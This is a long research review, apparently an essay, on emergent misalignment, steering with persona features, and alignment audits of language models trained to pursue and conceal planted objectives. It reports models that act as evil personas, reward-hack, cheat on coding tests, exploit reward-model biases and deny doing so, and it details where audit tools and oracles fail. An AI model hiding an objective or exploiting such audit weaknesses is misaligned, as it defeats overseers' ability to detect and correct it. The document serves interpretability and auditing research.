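The strongest feature was active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on prompts that try to make a chatbot adopt a character without rules. The researchers called it the "toxic persona". When they added it to the healthy GPT-4o, the model answered like a comically evil villain. When offered a single wish, for example, it asked for unlimited control over everyone's lives. When they subtracted the feature from models misaligned by different kinds of bad data, the misalignment subsided.

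Wang and colleagues suggest that a model trained on ordinary text learns to imitate many characters, including villains. Fine-tuning it on bad car advice would then strengthen a villain, because villains are more likely to give such advice, and the model would take on the villain's other habits too. The evidence from steering fits this account, but the villain is probably only part of the explanation. Adding the toxic persona made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not increase its factual errors, whereas adding a sarcasm feature did. No single feature reproduced any misaligned model's pattern of misbehaviour.

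The feature's average increase in activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the researchers' main set, but it did not measure the feature's influence on behaviour. The feature was also more active in models for which only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, yet these models scored 0% on the misalignment test. A version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also scored 0%, although the toxic persona feature was more active in it and it was more deceptive than a comparison model on other tests. A feature can therefore be active without visibly affecting the behaviour that researchers test, and a score of zero does not prove that a model is harmless.

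After reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers, versions of OpenAI's o3-mini sometimes named a persona themselves, referring in their written reasoning to a "bad boy" or similar character. They were still misaligned, though nobody tested whether mentioning the character changed individual answers.

The toxic persona feature ranked first among 1,000 candidates, but the researchers ranked them on the same 44 questions that they used to show its effects, so some of its apparent strength may be luck. The main text also reports no steering with randomly chosen features, which would have shown how often any feature can make the model misbehave.

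### Repeating the experiment on open models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues report the most detailed figures in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (August 2026). They ran similar experiments on four models with public weights: two from Google's Gemma family, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or computer security. For each misaligned model, they also fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on good answers from the same field.

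Each model answered eight open-ended questions 30 times, and GPT-4o-mini graded each model's 240 answers for alignment and coherence. Between 16.67% and 35% of the misaligned models' answers were misaligned, while each twin gave at most one misaligned answer.

Adding a single feature to a well-behaved model could cause more misaligned answers than the harmful fine-tuning had. The largest effect came from a feature in Gemma 3 27B that activates on attempts to turn the assistant into an evil version of itself. Adding it made 62.08% of answers misaligned, compared with a maximum of 35% after fine-tuning, and 9.58% of answers were incoherent. In the other models, the features that caused the most misalignment made about 35% of answers misaligned in Gemma 2 9B, 24.58% in Llama and 16.25% in Qwen, all with no more than 10% of answers incoherent.

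Subtracting features from the misaligned models often worked well too. The table shows some of the better results as percentages of answers, before and then after the edit, with incoherence in brackets.

| Model and feature subtracted | Medical | Legal | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, "Harmful Jailbreak Persona" | 35.0 → 5.4 (5.4 → 3.3) | 25.4 → 16.3 (7.1 → 9.2) | 27.1 → 6.3 (3.8 → 10.0) |
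| Gemma 3 27B, "AI Colonization Briefing" | 35.0 → 4.2 (5.4 → 7.1) | 25.4 → 8.8 (7.1 → 8.8) | 27.1 → 7.1 (3.8 → 10.0) |
| Gemma 2 9B, "Megalomaniacal Declarations" | 27.5 → 0.4 (7.1 → 5.8) | 16.7 → 0.4 (12.9 → 13.3) | 18.8 → 0.8 (15.4 → 13.3) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, "Propagandistic Praise" | 22.9 → 2.9 (7.5 → 5.4) | 23.8 → 2.1 (11.3 → 8.8) | 27.1 → 8.3 (17.9 → 22.9) |

Comparing a model with its twin measures the influence of the harmful fine-tuning. Gemma 3's medical model gave 84 misaligned answers out of 240 and its twin gave none, so the influence was 35 percentage points on these questions. Subtracting the jailbreak persona reduced the misaligned answers from 84 to 13. Vetter and colleagues do not report the twin's rate after the same subtraction, but it cannot be below zero, so the remaining influence is at most 5.4 percentage points.

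These numbers somewhat overstate the effect, because the researchers tried several strengths and reported the one with the lowest misalignment among those that kept incoherence acceptable. Eight questions are also a small sample of what people ask a chatbot.

The feature that causes the most misalignment when added to a model is not always the one that reduces it most when subtracted. Adding the feature "AI Colonization Briefing" to a healthy Gemma 3 made only 4.38% of its answers misaligned, yet subtracting it from the medical and legal models gave lower misalignment rates than subtracting any other tested feature. In Qwen, subtracting the feature that caused the most misalignment when added only lowered the misaligned legal model's rate from 21.25% to 17.92%. Researchers may therefore know that a feature can produce a behaviour without knowing that it is the cause in a particular model.

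As a control for the experiments that cause misalignment, Vetter and colleagues took three models and added to each 50 features drawn at random from the 200 whose activation had risen most after fine-tuning. The highest coherent rate of misalignment averaged 0.06% for random features in Gemma 2 and Llama, and 0.20% in Qwen. For features selected by reading their descriptions, it averaged 4.63%, 2.22% and 3.28% respectively. The averages for the selected features are low because most of those features did little.

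They report no such control for the experiments that suppress misalignment, where it would be particularly useful. Some subtractions hardly helped, and one raised the misalignment rate in Gemma 3's legal model from 25.42% to 30.83%, so disturbing the network does not always make it behave better. However, they also suppressed misalignment by adding features that the harmful fine-tuning had weakened. In Gemma 2's medical model, adding a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty cut the rate from 27.5% to 1.25%. Perhaps the model's misaligned tendency remained and the politeness hid it.

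In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on human-written web pages that strongly activated the misalignment features. The targeted feature became more active in 21 of 23 cases, but the fine-tuning did not reliably cause coherent misalignment, even after the researchers cleaned up the texts and paired them with suitable questions. This is another reason not to treat a feature's activation as a measure of its influence.

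### What steering costs

Researchers can also find a direction without a sparse autoencoder. To make a persona vector, they prompt a model to show a trait, prompt it to avoid the trait, and subtract the average activations in the second case from those in the first. They can use such vectors during training, but adding them while the model runs is simpler.

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) applied this method to 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, including personality traits, deception, writing styles and impersonations of famous people. For each behaviour, they made a vector from 200 examples and added it at layer 15. GPT-4.1 then scored the answers from 0 to 100 for coherence, relevance to the question and how strongly they showed the trait.

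Steering had slightly higher average trait scores than prompting the model to adopt a personality, both for personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) and for misaligned behaviours (71.3 against 69.4). For public figures, it scored only 51.4, while prompting scored 89.1. Steering can apparently make a model more sycophantic more easily than it can make the model talk like Marie Curie, which requires knowing something about her.

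Steering made the answers much less coherent and relevant than prompting did. Across all trials, coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting, while relevance averaged 44.0 with steering and around 80 with prompting. As Bas and Novak increased the strength, the trait at first became more pronounced and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. The averages include strengths that nobody would choose in practice, so they probably overstate how much careful steering harms answers. Vetter and colleagues mostly kept incoherent answers to 10% or less by choosing strengths with that limit in mind.

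A model that produces nonsense will also produce fewer harmful plans, so researchers have to report coherence alongside misalignment. Otherwise they might mistake general damage for the removal of a goal. Bas and Novak used prompting as their baseline and did not steer along random directions, so it is unclear from their results how much of the damage was specific to the trait and how much any equally large change would have caused. They also mostly studied adding traits on demand, which is easier to set up than removing a tendency learned in training.

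Contrary to the researchers' expectation, vectors that separated the positive and negative examples more clearly did not work better. Across the 50 behaviours, the correlation between separation and trait expression was −0.045, which is indistinguishable from zero. This raises a more general doubt, because the clarity of a difference in the activations did not predict how well the researchers could use it to change the model.

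### Whether finding the place tells you where to edit

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this problem more directly in research on facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, they asked whether the best place to change a fact is where a model seems to store it. They used GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights, and 652 facts that it could state correctly.

They located each fact with a method called causal tracing. Given the start of a sentence about which city the Space Needle is in, a model might assign a probability of 0.923 to "Seattle". If researchers add random noise to the model's representation of "The Space Needle", the probability drops to 0.001. They then restore the original activations in a few layers and leave the rest of the noisy run alone. If restoring them raised the probability to 0.462, these layers would have recovered half of what the noise destroyed:

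(0.462 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001) = 0.5

A high value suggests that these layers carry much of the information about the fact. Hase and colleagues then used ROME, an editing method that changes the weights in one layer, to make the model give a false answer. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of that answer, as a fraction of the largest possible rise.

Edits worked no better in the layers where tracing found the fact. The correlation between tracing results and edit success was close to zero in most layers and slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, which ROME normally edits. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

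That comparison could show little benefit from tracing, because ROME scored above 96% on average in every tested layer except the last, which left little variation to explain within most layers. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, including erasing a fact, which is closer to removing a goal. In these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and the tracing results never explained more than a further 3.2%.

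They suggest this is because information builds up as it passes through the layers, and an edit in one place can override what other layers contribute. Many layers could store a given fact, though only some do. So causal tracing may correctly show where the model carries the information but be a poor guide to where to change it.

These experiments concern short statements of fact in two fairly small models, and it isn't clear how well the results carry over to goals. Causal tracing had also helped earlier researchers in other ways, for example by showing that the last word of the subject was a good place to edit. But the result undermines the assumption that knowing better where something is stored will automatically lead to a better edit.

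If edits can succeed in many places in a model, a successful edit is weak evidence that researchers have found the right place. Wang and Veitch (2025) showed this in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, which studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a small language model with 1,024 attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text). Following earlier work, they used probes to find the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones.

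For each head, the researchers calculated the average difference between its activations for true and false answers, then added that difference to its activations while the model ran. This simple edit increased the model's truthfulness much more when applied to the 16 located heads than to random sets of 16, many of which could be edited with no noticeable effect. This result alone would probably lead a researcher to conclude that the located heads were special.

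Wang and Veitch then replaced the simple edit with one trained to make the model as truthful and informative as possible. In the located heads, the trained edit worked about as well as fine-tuning across all the heads, but it often worked just as well in the random sets. They also tried 24 single heads chosen at random and found five that were as effective, none of which the probes had rated highly. An edit to a single head could therefore control truthfulness, but there was no one place where the edit had to be made.

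A trained edit can learn to send later layers whatever signal produces the desired answer, so it can probably succeed from many places in the model, whereas adding a fixed direction works only if later layers already respond to that direction. Vetter and colleagues used fixed directions, and their random features had almost no effect, so the choice of feature mattered for causing misalignment. This is good evidence that the chosen features can influence the model's answers, but it does not show that the model becomes misaligned only through them.

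A random control also needs to be as powerful as the edit it checks. If researchers train an edit at the location they identified, they should train a control edit just as thoroughly somewhere else.

### How much of the effect comes from the explanation

Adding or subtracting a direction has the same effect on a model whatever people believe the direction represents. Subtracting the toxic persona feature would have reduced misalignment by the same amount even if the OpenAI researchers had misinterpreted it. They interpreted the feature only after selecting it for its effects, so their interpretation could not have caused those effects.

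The explanation therefore matters only insofar as it leads people to a better edit, which it sometimes does. Mini and colleagues had to know that channel 55 was a kind of map before they could choose which of its 256 numbers to change. Vetter and colleagues read descriptions of features to choose 126 candidates, and 25 of these caused misalignment when added. The size of a feature's increase after fine-tuning did not predict how well it would work. Features chosen at random from the same pool almost never caused misalignment, so reading the descriptions saved a great deal of searching.

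Developers should also compare an edit with what they could achieve without explaining the model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on a small amount of correct code. After 35 training steps, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned. Neither treatment required knowing about a toxic persona. But the model trained on health advice was more likely than the one trained on correct code to keep writing insecure code, so the health advice may have suppressed the broader misbehaviour without fully reversing what the model had learned.

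Subtracting a feature while a model runs is even less permanent. It doesn't change the weights that the harmful fine-tuning produced, so if the developers stop subtracting the feature, the model will answer as it did before.

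## Audits in which investigators look for a planted objective

Unlike researchers who subtract a known toxic persona from a model, developers may not know that their model has an unwanted objective. In an alignment audit, investigators look for hidden or unintended behaviour without knowing what they will find. To test how well audits work, researchers plant an objective in a model, train the model to hide it, and see whether investigators can identify it.

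### A model that learned to please flawed reward models

In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in which four human teams investigated a language model with a planted objective. The hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, networks that rate a language model's answers during reinforcement learning so that people don't have to rate every one. Reward models make systematic mistakes, which a language model can learn to exploit.

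*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Marks and colleagues trained the model, a variant of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. They first trained it on text that included invented documents about a research paper. The paper, supposedly from a group at the University of Oxford, listed 52 biases said to be shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as favouring recipes that include chocolate, and others were harmful, such as avoiding telling users to see a doctor. Marks and colleagues then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

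The documents give dozens of unrelated habits a common purpose, and there is some evidence that a model trained this way learns the purpose as well as the habits. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on the same documents, then trained it to prefer whichever of two answers exploited more biases. The answer pairs left out five biases that the replica had only read about in the documents, but after this training it exploited those five more often too.

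Finally, the researchers trained the replica not to reveal its objective. Before this training, an automated interviewer could get it to talk about reward models. For example, when asked why it gave odds alongside a percentage, the replica attributed this to a bias in reward models and cited the fictional Oxford study. Afterwards, the rate of such admissions fell to nearly zero, but the replica exploited the biases about as often as before.

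The version of the model that readily described the objective pursued it about as much as the version that hid it. However, the researchers measured exploitation on separate prompts, 100 for each bias they tested, so we can't tell from the results whether a model that has just described a bias will exploit it later in the same conversation.

Finding the objective is much easier with the training data, because an investigator can search it for "reward model" and read about the Oxford study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that earlier successes at auditing the original model relied crucially on such access. This includes some successes that appear to come from interpretability. Marks and colleagues had trained their sparse autoencoder on the invented documents. In later work, automated investigators succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but not with one trained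 without the documents.

Marks and colleagues also got some information by prompting the model in unusual ways. When they had it write the user's next message instead of its own, 1.2% of samples revealed something about reward-model biases, compared with 11.4% when they had it complete a third-person account of why an assistant was behaving strangely. Both techniques failed on the finished replica.

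Sheshadri and colleagues found a feature that was active both where the replica exploited a bias and on the documents about the biases, using an autoencoder that had not been trained on either. But the feature was also active on chemistry terms, and the researchers already knew what they were looking for. They are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that did not know this.

The auditing game tested whether teams could identify the model's objective, so it did not compare the model's behaviour before and after they did. That comparison would have been uninteresting because the investigation did not change the model's weights.

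### Asking a second model about the activations

Interpreting a sparse autoencoder takes work because somebody has to decide what each feature means. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers written questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained several and tested them on models that conceal information.

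Investigators first run the model under investigation on a prompt and record its activations. They then give the oracle a prompt containing a question and a row of placeholder symbols. At each placeholder, the software rescales a recorded activation to the length of the oracle's own activation and adds the two together. For example, if the recorded activation is (6, 8, 0), which has length 10, and the oracle's is (0, 3, 4), which has length 5, the software halves the recorded one to (3, 4, 0) and adds it to the oracle's to get (3, 7, 4). This is the same operation as steering, but applied to the oracle instead of the investigated model.

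Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about the instructions a model had received, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and in others the oracle had to give the words just before or after those whose activations were recorded. All the activations came from ordinary models, so the oracles were not trained on models with planted secrets.

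In one test, researchers fine-tuned models to play Taboo, a game in which the model gives hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, the secret was an encoded instruction that the model followed without mentioning it, and the oracle's advantage was smaller (59% compared with 52%).

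The researchers also fine-tuned six models on risky financial advice, dangerous sports or bad medical advice, mixed with ordinary conversations. They gave the oracle the difference between each model's activations and the original model's on the same prompt. The oracle identified the subject of the fine-tuning about as well as earlier interpretability methods. Yet only one of the six models showed emergent misalignment, and the models generally behaved well on questions about other subjects. An oracle can therefore detect what a model learned even when it has little influence on the model's answers. All these tests score the oracle's answers, and none measures the model's behaviour again after the oracle finds the secret.

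An oracle can also miss a secret that is present in the activations. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) studied Taboo models, each hiding one of five words, and found that oracles trained on these models' activations read them less well than oracles trained on the original model's. For Taboo models trained only on the game and willing to give hints, an oracle trained on the original model named the word 94% of the time. The rate was 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret word and 35% for oracles trained on a model with the same secret word.

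Each oracle in the last group had lost the ability to name one word, the one hidden by the model it was trained on. When a model was hiding both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on a "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and an oracle trained on a "moon" model did the reverse. A probe could still read the missing word from the oracle's activations. When the researchers removed what the oracle had learned in layers 18 to 23, it became more likely to say the word. Perhaps the oracle learned to treat the word as background, because traces of it were present throughout the training activations but the oracle was not asked for it in training.

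These results come from one small model, Qwen3-8B, and the differences were smaller for models trained to refuse questions about the secret. They still suggest that investigators should use an oracle trained on the original model, or several oracles with different training, and should not take an oracle's failure to find a secret as proof that there is none.

Investigators also need to know which answers to trust. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four oracles on Taboo, with 6,000 samples for each oracle and method of estimating confidence. Asking an oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 was useless for identifying correct answers. One oracle replied "100" almost every time. In random pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, the ratings favoured the correct answer only 40% to 53% of the time, depending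 on the oracle, where chance is 50%.

Asking the same question twenty times and counting how often the most common answer appeared worked much better, favouring the correct answer in 72% to 89% of pairs at a standard randomness setting. Giving the oracle the twenty possible words and comparing their probabilities worked better still. This raised accuracy from 22% to 59% for one oracle and from 41% to 65% for another, so the oracles often had more information than their free answers revealed. But an investigator looking for an unknown objective has no list of candidates that is sure to contain it. Torrielli and colleagues consider this case the hardest and the most important for audits, and recommend checking the answers by hand, starting with the most confident.

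### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

A single planted objective is a narrow basis for judging auditing tools. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess it, producing 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

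The researchers planted a behaviour by fine-tuning the model either on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, along with 3,000 ordinary ones, or on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which a model had shown it. To discourage confessions, they trained the model on answers rewritten to avoid revealing the behaviour. This worked better when they also penalised the original confessions.

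Before any audit, the researchers tested each of the 56 models on 50 scenarios designed to elicit its planted behaviour. Every model showed its behaviour more often than the original Llama did. This difference is a fair estimate of influence, since Llama is the same network without the added training. However, the difference also includes any other effects of that training.

The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the audited model and use one other tool, and at the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if another model judged that at least one guess was right. The researchers ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool.

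With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The most effective tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the network. It used another model to write varied opening texts, had the audited model continue them, and gave the agent all the results. Interpretability tools helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but only from 33.5% to 34.4% on models that had learned from conversations. Steering the model towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3% across all models.

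Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce relevant evidence without helping the agent. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool, could not separate the evidence from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a guess. So even an outside investigator needs more than an accurate reading of the model to identify its objective.

The most effective tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents, and helped much less with models trained on conversations. The documents give a model a written description of the behaviour, which an investigator may be able to get the model to reproduce. An objective that a model picks up in ordinary training probably has no such description behind it, so success on the document-trained models may well overstate how easily investigators would find such an objective.

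AuditBench uses 50 scenarios to measure how much a planted objective influences the model before investigators discover it. Each audit ends with ten guesses, which measure what the investigator has learned. The researchers don't run the scenarios again after the audit, so AuditBench doesn't measure whether discovering the objective changes its influence.

### Making the audited model describe itself

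An introspection adapter gets the description from the audited model itself. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers can add to a model and later remove. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained theirs as follows:

1. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, giving each a known behaviour, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context or always choosing the cheapest home.
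2. They added the same adapter to all the copies and trained only the adapter, so that each copy would describe its own behaviour when asked.
3. They trained the adapter further to prefer accurate descriptions to inaccurate ones.
4. They added the finished adapter to new models, whose behaviours it had not encountered.

On AuditBench, an agent with the adapter succeeded 59% of the time, which Shenoy and colleagues compare with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that uses the network's internals. The lead over the next-best tool may be smaller than it seems, because the AuditBench paper reports 58.0% for one of its tools. The adapter's coverage is more impressive, since it produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models, though all of them had been trained not to confess.

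The adapter was less successful with the replica of the reward-model pleaser. Over 100 questions, the replica described 16 of the 52 biases with the adapter and 2 without it. One of the 16 was a bias it had encountered in text but had not been rewarded for exploiting. None of its answers mentioned trying to please reward models. The adapter was trained on copies with one behaviour each, which may be why it revealed individual habits but not the objective that connects them.

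Objectives from a model's main training may be even harder to identify. The copies in the training set all came from the same original model, so they all shared whatever the original already did. To test whether this matters, the researchers planted two behaviours before training the adapter instead of after. The rate of correct descriptions fell from 22% and 26% to 8% and 10%, compared with zero without an adapter.

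Unlike reading activations, adding an adapter changes the network, so it might change the model's behaviour as well as its descriptions of itself. The audits score only the descriptions. Even if the adapter weakened the objective, removing the adapter would restore the model's original weights and behaviour.

### Turning activations into text and back

Oracles answer only the questions investigators think to ask, and adapters need a large collection of models with known behaviours. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues designed natural language autoencoders to avoid both limitations. In each autoencoder, one language model, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a few short passages of text, and a second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone.

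The verbaliser and the reconstructor both begin as copies of the model under investigation. The researchers first train them on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, because without this step the verbaliser produces nonsense. They then train the two together, which doesn't require anyone to label what the activations mean. The reconstructor learns to rebuild activations more accurately, and the verbaliser gets a higher reward when its text leads to a better reconstruction.

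The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gave an error of 10 and the reconstruction gave an error of 3, the score would be 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8. Anthropic has also used them to examine Claude models before release, but the planted objective allows a clearer test because the right answer is known.

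An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the original reward-model pleaser with different sets of tools. It succeeded if its final report established that the model knew of its reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon. Agents with the autoencoder could succeed without any access to the training data. The researchers had not reliably seen this with earlier tools. The autoencoder also raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data. Sparse autoencoders, by contrast, did not reliably help in either case. They revealed individual biases, such as one about chocolate in recipes, but not the idea of reward-model bias.

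In a typical successful audit, the agent asked for a recipe, for example, noticed chocolate in the answer, and ran the autoencoder on the model's activations from that answer. Some of the resulting text described the behaviour as a known reward-model bias. The autoencoder did not significantly increase the number of biases that agents found, so it mainly helped them connect the biases they had already seen. On the Llama replica, by contrast, introspection adapters revealed more habits but not the connection between them.

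The results depended heavily on the choice of layer. An autoencoder trained just before the middle of the network yielded references to reward models, while one trained two-thirds of the way through yielded only references to specific biases. Investigators of an ordinary model would not know in advance which layer to choose.

It is also unclear how much of the text came from the activation. The autoencoder's training data contained none of the invented documents, but its verbaliser began as a copy of a model that had been trained on them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the autoencoder's training drew out this hidden knowledge. That would still be useful to an investigator, but the verbaliser may sometimes have produced the Oxford study from what it had already learned, rather than from the activation. The researchers acknowledge that a verbaliser could in principle infer more than the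 activation contains.

Verbalisers invent details. Given a text about Korean royal records, one named a historical source that the text did not mention. Their claims about a text's general theme were true more often than their claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring words were true more often than those that appeared at only one. The researchers therefore look for repeated themes and check them by other methods.

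### Whether the text explains anything

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem goes beyond invented details, because text can get a high reconstruction score by identifying the right activation even if its account of the activation's role is false. Suppose the text says that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to identify the activation, so the second part, about what the activation does, could be false without lowering the score.

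Other tests intervene in the network. When researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found a feature that seemed to represent Texas. They replaced it with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the feature had played some other role, the answer would probably not have changed in this way.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether accuracy affects the score. Deleting true claims from the text made the reconstruction worse than deleting false ones did. But these claims were about what the model had read, not what it was doing with the information, so the test doesn't answer the objection.

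Šekrst and Geld add that investigators lack other methods of checking where they most need them. With a planted objective, a grader can compare the agent's report with the truth, but nobody knows the truth about an objective that a released model might have. They seem right about the reconstruction score but too pessimistic about the alternatives. Investigators can intervene in a network without a planted objective, and Šekrst and Geld propose a suitable test. An investigator edits the part of the text that describes the activation's role, then has the reconstructor produce one activation from the original text and another from the edited text. If the two activations are the same, the score is no evidence for that part. If they differ, the investigator can add the difference to the model's activations and see whether its behaviour changes as the edited text predicts.

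### What an audit would need to measure influence

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind on Claude Opus 4.6. They asked the model for an odd number but told it that even numbers would earn a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the autoencoder's text and added the resulting difference to the model's activations at a single point in the prompt. This edit made the model much more likely to give an odd number and worked better than adding a random vector.

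In this experiment, researchers measured behaviour before and after using an explanation, with a control. The effect is fragile, because the model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. The goal also came from the prompt, not from training. Šekrst and Geld point out that the added vector may act like a statement that even numbers are penalised. If so, the edit gave the model new information about the reward without changing its tendency to seek rewards.

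AuditBench already has most of what researchers would need to run the hotel test on a larger scale. The original Llama could be the twin, and the agent's right and wrong guesses could be the true and false notes in the prompt. Researchers would then only have to rerun the 50 scenarios.

The model that tries to please reward models would allow a more demanding test, because its objective covers dozens of habits. Researchers could tell the model that it puts chocolate in recipes to please reward models, then measure the other 51 biases as well. If the model stopped adding chocolate but kept its other habits, the explanation would have suppressed one habit while the objective continued to drive the rest. If the model also stopped exploiting biases that nobody had mentioned, and a false explanation did not have the same effect, that would be much stronger evidence that the objective itself had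 lost influence.

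## How an outside explanation differs from a model's own understanding

When an auditor works out that the hotel assistant favours one chain, the explanation is in the auditor's notes. The assistant would have its own understanding only if it represented the favouritism internally and its later computation could use that representation, for example to choose a different hotel. Putting the auditor's explanation in the prompt is one way to create such a representation. A model might also acquire one in training, without being told.

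Information about a model's goal can be accessible at three levels. An investigator may be able to decode it from the model's activations with a probe, and the model may be able to report it when asked. The model may also use it to regulate its behaviour, as the assistant would if it detected its pull towards the chain and corrected for it, and only this third level would reduce the goal's influence.

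Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, compared what a probe could decode from a model's activations with what the model could report. They tested copies of OLMo 3 32B from different stages of its training. They gave each copy nine numbered sentences, added a vector to its activations while it read one of them, and then asked it which one. In an early copy, trained on 8.4 billion tokens, a linear probe identified the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 11.1% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. In the finished base model (the version before developers train it to be an assistant), the probe scored 99.1% and the model 89.6%.

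The early copy may have failed partly because it could not yet follow a question. The gap also depends on the layer at which researchers add the vector. The finished model scored 89.6% when they added it at layer 0, but only 37.7% when they added it at layer 6.

Before training, when the weights were random, the probe scored 37.2%, compared with 11.3% with shuffled labels. A random network doesn't understand anything, so a successful probe is very weak evidence of a model's own understanding.

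### Four criteria for introspection

A correct report isn't enough either, because it can have the wrong cause. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, requires a model's description of its internal state to meet four criteria, which the hotel assistant can illustrate:

1. The description must be accurate. If the assistant says that it favours the chain, it must really favour it.
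2. The description must causally depend on the state. If the assistant did not favour the chain, it would have to say something different.
3. The causal influence must be internal. An assistant that reads its last five recommendations and notices a pattern is using evidence that anyone could use.
4. The model must register the state internally before reporting it. Suppose the concept of the chain is strongly active. The assistant might start a sentence with "I am thinking about" and finish it with the chain's name only because that is now the likeliest next word.

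Lindsey does not directly demonstrate that the model internally registers its own state, but instead asks the model whether it notices an unexpected thought, because answering "yes" requires a step beyond simply saying an active concept.

### Planting a thought and asking about it

Lindsey tested whether a model's reports depend on its internal states by planting states whose content was known. This form of steering is called concept injection. Lindsey recorded the model's activations for the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a word, then subtracted the average activations for other words to get a vector for the concept. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into its activations, and added the vector while asking whether it detected an injected thought.

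A trial counted as a success only if the answer was coherent, claimed to detect a thought before mentioning the word, and identified the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Injecting the same vectors during unrelated questions did not make it answer "yes" more often, so a general bias toward "yes" doesn't explain its claims of detection.

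Most trials failed. In one failure, after Lindsey injected "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and then remarked that the ocean remained calm. The concept had influenced the answer without the model recognising it, and a learned objective might do the same.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's answer where it did not belong, and the model called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional. Apparently the model uses its earlier activations to judge whether it meant to say something. The experiment also shows that researchers can make a model claim an intention it never had.

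These results may not apply to learned objectives, because Lindsey told the model in the prompt what to look for. When Lindsey asked the model only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it seemed aware of the injected concept in 2 of 50 trials.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) investigates how detection works, mainly in Google's Gemma 3 27B. Some features in the layers soon after the injection, called evidence carriers, respond to the disturbance. Later features, called gates, make the model answer "no" by default. The evidence carriers suppress the gates, and the model then says that it detects something. Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but these suppress the same gates. Identifying the concept depends mostly on other mechanisms in later layers.

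A model can therefore detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is. This may limit how well the mechanism works for learned objectives, since an objective present since training may not register as a disturbance. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) offers some evidence that the mechanism is more general. It found that the components that detect anomalies also help a model report signals from its own processing, though the models had been fine-tuned to make such reports.

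Training also affects whether a model reports what it detects. OLMo 3.1 32B could tell trials with injected thoughts from ordinary ones only after its developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. Earlier versions often reported an injected thought when there was none. In Gemma, ablating the direction that controls refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. The researchers suspect that training models to refuse requests also teaches them to deny having thoughts. If so, a model that denies having an objective may still contain the information needed to report it.

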